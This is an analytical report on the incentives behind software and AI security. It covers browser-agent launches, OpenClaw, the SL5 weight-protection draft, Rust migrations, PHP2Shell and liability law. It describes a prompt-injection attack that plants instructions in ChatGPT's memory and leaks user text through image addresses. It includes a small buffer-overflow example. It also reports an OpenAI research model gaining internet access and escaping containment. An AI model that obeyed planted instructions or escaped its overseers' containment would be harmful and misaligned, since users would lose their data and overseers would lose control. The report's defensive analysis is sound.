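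Most of these figures concern Microsoft's own systems, which is appropriate because the 2023 hackers used one of Microsoft's keys. Shutting down an unused application removes one way for attackers to get in, with little disruption to anyone. But the figures measure work done and don't show whether break-ins became rarer or less harmful. Some also lack a total for comparison, so a reader cannot tell, for example, whether 732,000 resources is nearly all of those that needed closing or a small part.

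In September 2026 the company's leaders said they were seeing results (Geller 2026, *Accountability, oversight and AI*). An outside check would be more convincing. The Cyber Safety Review Board had proposed one, in which CISA would ask the large cloud companies every year which protections they had in place, then publish their answers and the names of any that refused.

Microsoft's two big security campaigns, in 2002 and since 2023, both followed public embarrassment. The second campaign shows that the first did not last. The timing of both suggests that the company already had the engineers and the money, and moved them to security when poor security had begun to damage Microsoft as well as its customers.

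### Agents sold with a known weakness

Recall's flaws surprised buyers. The makers of agents that use a browser or a whole computer, however, sold their products even after announcing that attackers could hijack them through prompt injection.

When Anthropic introduced an agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it reported that attacks in its own tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% of the time with them. The company first offered the agent to 1,000 paying users, saying it wanted to learn about real attacks before a wider release, and later opened it to many more subscribers. Even with the protections, an attacker could expect to succeed about once in nine attempts, so the limit on users was probably the most important protection during the initial release.

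OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. The browser's agent can click, type and buy things on websites where the user is logged in. That same week, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. OpenAI offered a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins, so that an attacker who hijacks it can steal less. In December the company added that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be completely solved.

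Attacks on such products have worked in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one on ChatGPT's Mac application, which keeps notes about the user in a feature called Memories. If the user opened a single hostile document or web page, it could get the model to save the attacker's instructions as one of these notes. The application then read the note in every later conversation and sent the user's words to the attacker by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server, with those words in the image's address. A security researcher found this flaw, and most of the other cases in the paper are also researchers' demonstrations, so they are better evidence of customers' exposure than of their losses.

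Both companies followed part of CISA's advice by prominently warning users about risks they could not remove, as the 2023 guidelines recommend. But customers who know that prompt injection is unsolved still do not know which web page will contain an attack, so they are left to supervise the agent themselves, which secure by design was supposed to avoid.

Delaying a release is useful when there is a known repair to carry out, as there was for Recall. In the worked example, three months of security work cut the probability of a breach by 10 percentage points and so avoided $20 million of expected harm. If nobody knows how to fix the weakness, three months might cut the probability by only 1 point. The delay would then avoid $2 million of expected harm and still cost $10 million, so even a maker that bore all of the harm would ship. With prompt injection, the more important decision is how much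 the agent may do. Because customers pay for agents that can do more, commercial pressure pushes makers to permit more, which increases the danger.

The evidence that this pressure determined the launches is again indirect. Anthropic and OpenAI may have judged that the agents' usefulness outweighed the risk, or that they could learn to defend such products only through real use. Attacks on Anthropic's browser agent have since become much less likely to succeed, which is consistent with the second reason, although the models also improved for other reasons.

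### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the programmer Peter Steinberger, became very popular in early 2026. It runs on the owner's computer, where it can read files and messages and carry out commands. Many users gave it access to their email and other accounts, even though its documentation warned that no setup was perfectly secure.

Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons from a public site called ClawHub. An add-on contains instructions for the model and often code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares add-ons with web pages, which also load code from elsewhere. A browser can identify the address each script came from and confine the script, for example by keeping an embedded advertisement away from the rest of the page. An agent cannot reliably do either. In February 2026, the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it examined on ClawHub, or about 12%,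 were malicious.

OpenClaw is free, so its insecurity is hard to blame on sales. Its users wanted a powerful agent and either accepted the risk or did not understand it. Popularity can still benefit a developer who charges nothing, and OpenAI hired Steinberger that same month. But the main lesson is that customers, as well as companies, want capable agents. If a careful maker leaves out a dangerous function, some customers will get it from a less careful one or from a volunteer. An open-source project also has no executive who can take ownership of customers' security as CISA wanted.

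### Protecting model weights from states

AI companies should need less persuasion to protect their own model weights. Attacks by powerful states are the hardest to defend against, and even a willing company faces very high costs in doing so.

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the fifth and highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They aim for protection that could "plausibly thwart" an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with knowledge years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion.

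In the draft, a company does its most sensitive research on a network with no connection to the outside world. It keeps the model weights in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building. Every program must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave. The most unusual measure is a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclave per second, which protects the weights even if an attacker has defeated all the software.

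Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network makes it harder to steal a model unnoticed. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the connection physically cannot carry more than 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft takes 231 days of continuous copying, and the company has a good chance of noticing. Researchers can still receive the model's written answers, because text is small.

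The table lists some of the main requirements. The last column is an inference from what the rules would forbid.

| Requirement | Attack it addresses | What it would slow down or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Remote break-ins | Downloading code and data, and serving the model to customers online |
| Tested and signed code in the enclaves | Malicious or careless programs | Trying out a new idea the same day |
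| A limit on data leaving an enclave | Copying of the weights | Training one model at several sites |
| Automated and human screening of outside data | Poisoned training data | Using a new dataset |
| Background interviews, and two people for critical operations | Spies among the staff | Hiring, and urgent repairs at night |
| Shielded buildings with controlled entrances | Physical intrusion, and reading the signals that equipment gives off | Opening new offices, and working from home |

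The limit on outgoing data could affect training most, because a company that trains one model across several sites has to keep exchanging large updates between them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may become infeasible, and speculatively suggest carrying encrypted drives between the sites once a day instead.

The measure in the first row of the table has an even larger commercial consequence, because a company cannot sell access to a model over the internet if the model sits on a network with no internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and earns more by using its best model internally than by selling it. Until a company reaches that point, the strictest protection conflicts directly with its main source of income.

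Some of the requirements are also beyond any single company's control. Current AI chips do not meet them, and chip makers need years to add security features. It is unclear whether private background checks can detect a state's spies, or whether any filter can reliably find poisoned data. The draft treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, but leaves specific measures to a later version. This threat is no longer hypothetical, because models under test reached outside systems in 2026.

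AI companies have committed to much less than this. Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's Stuckey both contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse it. The nonprofit behind the draft, founded in March 2025, aims only for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to the highest level within six months of deciding to. When Anthropic strengthened the protection of its weights in May 2025, it aimed to counter threats such as criminal groups and excluded state programmes that target the company specifically.

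The option to slow down later suits companies that are afraid of falling behind, because they can wait until the danger is obvious. It works only if they start early on the slow parts, such as buildings and chips, which they will not be able to buy in six months at any price.

### What people in the field think is missing

*AI Security Priorities*, a study published in July 2026, gives some idea of how people in the field see these obstacles. Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and refined the results in a workshop. The participants ranked possible projects twice, by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Specialists then wrote a section on each project.

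A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance, followed by better sharing of threat and incident information. Technical protections for weights also ranked high, with secure hardware enclaves fourth and a tamper-proof storage module eighth. The top three projects by cost-effectiveness were a public collection of security guidance, specifications for the most demanding red teaming, and incident response plans, none of which is among the ten most important. A company with a limited budget and a launch date would be tempted to start with the cheap projects, and could report real progress while its weights remained poorly protected.

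Gekker and colleagues list distribution, integration into existing systems, organisational capacity and cost among the barriers that delay protections even where a fix exists. Only cost is plainly about money; a company may want a fix but lack the people to install it. They also call for public investment in measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". Under the decision rule, these are measures whose benefit to society exceeds their cost but whose benefit to the company does not.

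Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Two of them are founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. Specifications for red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. Both could bring Irregular business. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method could have favoured such results.

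Irregular does not sell national deterrence, the study's top priority, so its commercial interests are less likely to have shaped that choice. But the people interviewed may also have had interests, since leaders of AI companies would welcome priorities that put part of the cost on the government. The study is also not independent of the SL5 draft, because Gekker and two of his co-authors are listed as contributors to that draft. The study is a useful record of what a small, well-informed group believes, but it is weak evidence of which projects would prevent the most harm.

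### When companies held back

Two decisions in 2026 count against the view that AI companies always put speed first.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to selected organisations, including large software makers, so they could find and repair flaws in widely used programs before attackers had similar tools. The company gave up sales to protect people who were mostly not its customers, which the simple economic account does not predict.

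Several circumstances made it easier for Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The danger was concrete, and outsiders could measure it. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote, in its December 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat the institute's small test network. If no competitor sold anything comparable, customers without access had no better alternative, so Anthropic lost less business with each month of restriction than it would have with close competitors. It could also keep selling its other models. And if criminals had used Mythos Preview for a large attack, everyone would have known whose model it was. The restriction may also have been good publicity, which makes the company's motives hard to separate.

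The case also differs in kind from the others, because Anthropic was protecting the public from harm by possible customers, while CISA's principles are about protecting customers from attackers.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

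The pause lasted only 11 days, and no customer was waiting for a finished product. OpenAI also had its own reason to act, because the failure happened inside the company and a worse one would have harmed it among the first. The pause is good evidence that a leading company will interrupt its most valuable work when it sees that its containment has failed. It is weaker evidence that a company will act to prevent such a failure, because OpenAI introduced the stricter rules only after the model had escaped.

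In both cases, as with Recall, the company's leaders faced a specific danger that would embarrass them personally if they ignored it, and they could respond with a short delay or a partial release. The makers of browser agents had a publicly known weakness, but no particular attack forced them to make a decision, and a delay of a few weeks would not have fixed the weakness. To achieve a similar effect, they would have had to sell a less capable agent for as long as the weakness lasted.

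## What secure engineering costs and yields, and how AI changes both

Software makers rarely publish what their security work cost or how many break-ins it prevented. Memory safety is an exception, because Google has tracked vulnerabilities in Android for years while moving new code to languages that prevent memory errors. Its figures suggest that secure engineering can save time as well as prevent flaws. AI may now lower the cost of secure engineering for other makers, but it also helps attackers exploit flaws that remain in older code.

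### What a memory error is

Suppose that the web shop's server contains this fragment of C:

```
char name[8];
int  is_admin = 0;
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves eight bytes of memory for a visitor's name, the second records that the visitor is not an administrator, and the third copies in whatever the visitor typed. C does not check whether the entry fits. If the compiler has placed `is_admin` directly after `name` and someone types nine letters, the ninth overwrites the zero, and the program treats the visitor as an administrator. A longer entry may let an attacker overwrite the address at which the program continues and make it run the attacker's code. The hacker magazine Phrack published a guide to this technique in November 1996, as Zabierek and Lord recalled on its thirtieth anniversary.

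Other memory errors come from using or releasing memory at the wrong time. In a use-after-free error, a program releases a block of memory for reuse but later uses the old address to access it. By then the block may hold data that an attacker supplied, which the program processes as if it were valid. Releasing the same block twice can do similar damage.

Java and Go prevent most of these errors by checking each access and running a garbage collector, which finds memory that the program no longer needs and releases it. The programmer gives up some control over memory and timing, which is a drawback in the core of an operating system. Rust instead gives each piece of data one owner. The program releases the memory when the owner goes out of use, and the compiler rejects code that might use the data afterwards. Rust also stops the program if it tries to reach past the end of a list. In the example,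 the nine-letter name would cause an error instead of creating an administrator.

Engineers sometimes need operations that the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Rust allows these in blocks marked `unsafe`, which reviewers can search for and examine.

### What Google measured on Android

Google introduced Rust to Android as an alternative to C and C++, and focused on new code instead of rewriting old code. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

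By 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. Google fixed the flaw, a write past the end of a buffer in unsafe code that reads images, before any public release. Android's standard memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway, because the allocator surrounds large blocks with guard pages that crash the program when a stray write touches them. Google still needs this second layer of defence because about 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

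Vander Stoep called the effect on development speed the biggest surprise. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google also rolled back medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ changes. If the language caused these differences, then this kind of security saves money on new code, and even a maker that cares only about profit should choose it.

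The figures do not quite prove that, because nobody assigned the languages at random. Engineers may have kept using C++ where new code had to fit closely with old C++ code, and such changes are probably harder to get right. Vander Stoep compared only changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so a difference in skill is a less likely explanation. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training people and building tools. Vander Stoep suspects that reviews of Rust became much faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience, so a company just starting with Rust will probably have a slower first year.

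The comparison of flaws per line is also biased towards Rust, because researchers have searched Android's C and C++ code for many years and most of the Rust code is much newer. But the gap is so large that this hardly matters. If Google eventually found 100 memory errors in the same 5 million lines of Rust, the rate would be 20 per million, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

Rust's contribution to the fall in total vulnerabilities is harder to estimate. Google used other defences in the same years, and adding less new C++ would have reduced new memory errors whatever replaced it. The data also covers only one class of vulnerability. A Rust program can still be vulnerable to SQL injection, and a model server written in Rust is as open to prompt injection as one written in C++.

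### Rewriting old code with AI

Google's approach leaves old code in its original language. OpenSSF had told CISA that nobody could afford to rewrite all of the world's C and C++, but rewriting has since become much cheaper.

Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. His team tested every change with a tool that detects memory errors and fed Bun unusual inputs around the clock, yet it kept having to fix use-after-free bugs and similar faults. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

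Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had it write a guide from the results. Other copies of Claude then determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he let up to 64 copies work at once on all 1,448. One copy translated each file, and at least two others, which saw only the new code, looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner mostly watched the process and changed the instructions when he saw a recurring mistake. He merged the new version once it had passed Bun's whole test suite, with more than a million checks, on all six platforms.

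At list prices the computing cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, during which they could not have added features or fixed security problems. He says the team would never have done that. Such projects also tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that the new one must copy. The port's largest reduction was in lost time, which made up most of the cost of waiting in the decision rule.

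The port caused 19 known regressions (bugs in things that had worked before), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line in Zig both checked a condition and updated a list. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the finished program, so the list was no longer updated.

Another regression shows a security benefit of Rust. The old code contained an error that could make it write just past the end of a list. In Rust, which checks for this by default, the same error stopped the program instead of corrupting its memory. Zig could have done this too, but the team had switched on its safety checks only in the Windows version.

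Bun was an unusually good candidate for such a port. Its tests are in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the new version, and the engineer in charge had written much of the original. About 4% of the new code is unsafe, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. The reviewing copies caught, for example, a use-after-free bug in Rust code that compiled without errors, which occurred because a C library still held the memory's address. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from the publicity. Willison (2026) provides independent evidence that the port is in real use, having found the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

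Bun's port cost about 31 cents a line. At that rate, rewriting 10 billion lines of C and C++ would cost about $3 billion, which the software industry could afford if companies split the cost. Most old programs would cost more per line, because few have tests as thorough as Bun's, and someone would have to write such tests before trusting a translation.

### Proofs instead of tests

A test shows that a program handles one input correctly, while formal verification proves mathematically that it handles every input of a certain kind correctly. Formal verification has existed for decades, but applying it to a single program took experts years, so few software makers could afford it.

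Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs, and each already had small test programs for this purpose. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into precise statements of what the program must never do, and Claude wrote the proofs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

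No person could read that much, but nobody has to, because a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. A mistake by Claude would therefore make a proof fail, not make an unsafe program look safe. This is a better basis for trust than a second model's opinion of the code. Some proofs failed at first because the program had a bug, and these failures led Claude to find and repair hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

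The guarantees are narrower than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main limits. The proofs cover 239 test programs, but not functions that those programs never call. They apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor type much less common in servers and phones than Intel's or Arm's. A maker that compiles the same library for another processor needs a new proof, and may need one after each change to the code.

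The proofs also show only that a program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The web shop's login program could meet that standard and still let an attacker in as Alice, because SQL injection does not crash anything. To rule that out, somebody would have to define a correct login and prove that the program follows the definition. The project did one such proof, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib matches its published specification, but few business applications have a specification that exact.

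Galois, a security company that specialises in verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that cheap proofs could end the race to patch one vulnerability after another. This is most plausible for small components that many products share, such as libraries that read images or compressed files. It could also apply to AI agents. Nobody can prove that a language model will ignore a hostile email, but the interpreter in a design like CaMeL is ordinary software, so its maker could try to prove that it never sends a file without first checking the policy.

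### The security of code that AI writes

AI also writes much new code, and the savings from better tools will be smaller if that code contains more flaws. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-generated code can spread vulnerable software at scale. The experts they consulted ranked research on secure code generation fifth in importance.

Part of the problem is that coding agents receive incomplete instructions. A developer at the shop might ask for "a search box for old orders" without mentioning SQL injection. An experienced colleague would know to use a parameterized query, but an agent might not. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) reports an experiment in which a code generator received security requirements along with each task. Its code passed 93.0% of the security tests on a public benchmark, up from 77.4% without them. On a second benchmark, the requirements worked nearly as well as a prompt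 that the benchmark's designers had written with the tests in mind.

Farinha works for a security engineering company and took the requirements from a manual he wrote, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Benchmark tests also find only the flaws their designers thought of. Still, the result suggests that much insecure AI code comes more from missing instructions than from a lack of ability. The remaining failure rate would still matter in a large product. If better instructions cut failures to less than a third, but AI lets a team write four times as much code, the team would have more flaws than before.

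The secure by default principle applies to coding tools too. A tool that relies on developers to know which security instructions to add is like a product that comes with a hardening guide. Its maker could supply the requirements automatically. Compilers and libraries can also enforce some rules. Rust's compiler rejects a use after free in safe code whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a library that accepts only parameterized queries prevents an agent from using it to run any other kind. Farinha's requirements leave memory safety to the language for this reason, so supplying requirements and enforcing rules through tools work best together.

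### The PHP emergency of October 2026

AI has also made it riskier to leave known flaws unfixed. PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had two such flaws that were more than ten years old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but could not find a way to exploit them, so PHP's developers left them alone. That was a reasonable use of scarce time. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to turn the bugs into working attacks, now known as PHP2Shell.

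The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of the flaws. PHP limits how much memory a request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data incomplete and later treat it as complete, which corrupted memory. Under the right conditions, an attacker without a password could use the flaws to run code on the server. PHP's core is written in C, and safe Rust would have ruled out most errors of this kind.

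The researchers reported the flaws to the foundation privately, and over several months it arranged for the largest web hosts to get the patches first. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that slow, consensus-based decisions and a shortage of specialists delayed one of the fixes for months. When the flaws' CVE numbers leaked, the foundation had to bring the release forward to 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) describes how a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages of the new versions.

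Many organisations took their websites offline that day as a precaution, so the shutdowns do not show that anyone had broken in (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The Dutch national cybersecurity centre was among them (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). No wave of mass break-ins followed, and by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The shutdowns may be one reason so little happened, and Whittaker also credits the private warnings and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws.

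Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But Whittaker cites Amazon's finding that someone was exploiting the flaws before the public announcement. Whether those attackers got the details from someone who knew about them or found the flaws themselves, the defenders' lead was smaller than OpenAI suggested.

Two days after the October patches, somebody publicly disclosed another PHP flaw that let attackers run code on a server. PHP's developers were still preparing the fix on 19 November, almost four weeks later, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026).

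### Better products or more patches

A hopeful view is that discoveries like these will force makers to build securely. A maker could once leave an obscure flaw alone because few attackers had the skill to exploit it. Now that AI supplies some of that skill, flaws left by old shortcuts are more likely to lead to a break-in. This raises Δp, the amount by which security work lowers the probability of a breach in the decision rule. Removing a whole vulnerability class also becomes more attractive when the alternative is to repair its flaws one by one indefinitely. Sumner left Zig for this reason. He wrote that his team could have kept fixing Bun's memory errors one at a time "in perpetuity".

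The more pessimistic view is that AI finds flaws much faster than people can repair them. Anthropic has used Claude to search open-source software for flaws since early 2026 and publishes the totals. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
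| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

If the two sets of figures count the same things, the share of flaws patched doubled while the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between the two counts. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. But some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and many of the reports were recent.

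The reports are only a small part of what Claude has found. By 22 May it had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8% as real, so most of the unchecked ones may be real too. That rate somewhat overstates the work ahead because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also sends the most serious findings first.

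Customers still have work to do after the maintainers release a patch. A shop that had installed every update to WordPress, the popular website software, was still exposed to PHP2Shell, because the flaws were in PHP, which WordPress runs on. Zabierek and Lord doubt that customers can keep up by following the current advice to install updates faster and use AI for defence.

Customers also face attacks that need no new vulnerability. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026. It attributes the break-ins to stolen login details, weak passwords and missing multi-factor authentication. Safer default settings might have stopped this attacker, but finding and patching more bugs would not have.

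So far, more evidence supports the gloomier reading. The backlog is documented, while Bun is only one project, and its owner also sells the AI that rewrote it. The hopeful reading may still prove right for large companies, which have engineers, money and customers who can leave. It doesn't fit PHP well. The foundation is changing how it makes security decisions, but it has no sales to protect, and Whittaker reports that large technology companies depend on its work without paying their share. Bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

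AI can ease part of this burden by writing and testing patches, as Claude did for the libraries it verified. Someone who knows the project, often a volunteer, must still decide whether to accept each patch. Moving a component to a safer language would prevent many future reports, but maintainers would have to find time for it while urgent patches keep arriving.

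## Laws, liability and purchasing rules that shift the cost to makers

AI can make security work cheaper, but a maker that bears little of the harm from a breach may still skip it. Governments can make the maker compensate victims (liability), set requirements and fine makers that miss them (regulation), or buy only from makers that meet a standard (purchasing). Each approach changes a different part of the maker's decision rule, which is to do the work and accept the delay only if its share of the avoidable harm, s × Δp × L, exceeds the cost of both, c + m × t.

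### Why US software makers have largely escaped liability

A US customer can sue a software maker for breach of contract, but the maker usually writes the contract. The terms typically promise little about security and limit compensation to what the customer paid over the past year. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) says that makers use their market position to "fully disclaim liability by contract", which gives them less reason to test products before release.

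Victims who have no contract with the maker, such as the shop's customers, have to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between private parties. In most states, the economic loss rule generally prevents them from suing in tort over a defective product unless it injured someone or damaged other property. Break-ins mostly cause financial losses, so the rule blocks many claims that might succeed if the same carelessness had caused a fire.

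A victim who gets past this rule usually still has to prove that the product was defective or the maker careless. US courts can order a company to hand over documents about design and training, but the process is slow and expensive, and few people would start it over a minor harm such as a leaked address. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, overstates the difficulty when it calls this an "impossible burden" because a few companies hold the evidence.

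Judges have also disagreed about whether software is a product, though this may be changing for AI. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The case concerned a teenager's death, so it does little to help people who have only lost money. Still, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes suits under existing law as one of the main ways to get compensation while Congress moves slowly.

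### The 2023 proposal for liability with a safe harbour

The Biden administration wanted Congress to change this. Under its 2023 strategy, makers would owe a duty of care to consumers, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure, and would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Makers with market power could no longer disclaim all liability by contract. If a company built an open-source component into a commercial product, the company, not the component's developer, would be responsible for it.

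The proposal also included a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they could show that they had followed specified good practices. The administration planned to draw on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework for these practices and to update them as tools improved.

A safe harbour can strengthen a maker's incentive to do the security work it covers, even though it reduces the maker's liability. In the worked example, three months of security work costs the maker $10 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million breach from 15% to 5%. Suppose courts make the maker pay a fraction f of any harm, and leave aside its other losses. If the maker is liable regardless of its precautions, it expects to pay f × $30 million without the work and f × $10 million with it. The work saves f × $20 million, so the maker does it if f is above one half. With a safe harbour, a maker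 that does the work pays no compensation, so the work saves the full f × $30 million and the maker does it if f is above one third.

The disadvantage is that victims of the remaining breaches get nothing, and the maker has no legal reason to go beyond the list. If the list omits prompt injection, a maker could qualify while selling an agent that a hostile email can control. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for advanced AI, argued that liability for severe harm with "no blanket safe harbor" would give companies' other duties consequences. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which companies get immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. An auditor could look for weaknesses that a fixed list omits, but a maker that chooses and pays its auditor has the same reason to pick a lenient one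 as it did under the Common Criteria.

Congress never passed the proposal, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 departed from it. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the new strategy's promise to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability". The quote doesn't specify whose liability, but alongside a promise of lighter regulation, it more likely means protecting companies from liability than exposing them to it. The s in the decision rule is therefore about as small for US software makers as it was in 2023.

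### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace one from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to make it national law, and it applies to products that makers put on the market after that date. It expressly covers software and AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet.

Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation from the maker of a product, and from the maker of any defective component, for death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The claimant must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker pays for the damage rather than a fixed fine.

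The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A maker cannot exclude its liability to victims by contract or reduce it because a criminal exploited the flaw. It can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, because makers of browser agents have publicly described the problem as unsolved.

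This raises s, but only for some kinds of harm. These include destroying data but not leaking it, although more than half of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* resulted in stolen data. Victims of a leak have to rely on EU data protection law, which mainly regulates the organisations that handle personal data.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest thing to a secure by design law. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Makers must deliver products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also list components in an SBOM, run a vulnerability disclosure policy, and supply free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. These duties overlap heavily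 with CISA's voluntary pledge, but the Act makes them mandatory.

The maker has to produce evidence that its product meets the requirements before anything goes wrong. It assesses the risks, documents how the product complies and signs a declaration. Some sensitive types of product also need an outside assessment. National authorities can demand the documents, test the product and order the maker to withdraw it. For breaches of the main requirements, they can impose fines of up to €15 million or, if the maker's worldwide annual turnover exceeds €600 million, up to 2.5% of that turnover.

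Since 11 September 2026, the law as adopted has required makers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Its design requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The law covers AI software that a customer installs, along with any cloud processing that the maker designed for it. It generally does not cover services that run only in the cloud, so it will exclude many AI products. The meaning of "known exploitable vulnerabilities" is also unclear for AI agents. Prompt injection is so well known that a strict reading might keep most agents off the market. But the requirement depends on the maker's risk assessment, and a maker could argue that an agent with few privileges is safe enough. Authorities may not settle the question until they bring the first cases.

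A fine gives the maker a reason to do the work even if no breach occurs. For the maker that bears 20% of the harm, delaying release costs $10 million but avoids only $4 million of expected losses. If shipping early also risked a $15 million fine, the maker would wait if it thought the chance of the fine was above 40%, because 0.4 × $15 million covers the remaining $6 million. A regulator with few inspectors would struggle to convince makers that the chance is that high. The duty to supply free updates may therefore have more effect, because it applies to every product. It makes the maker pay for some of its own technical debt, so careful early work saves it money later.

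### Article 15 of the AI Act

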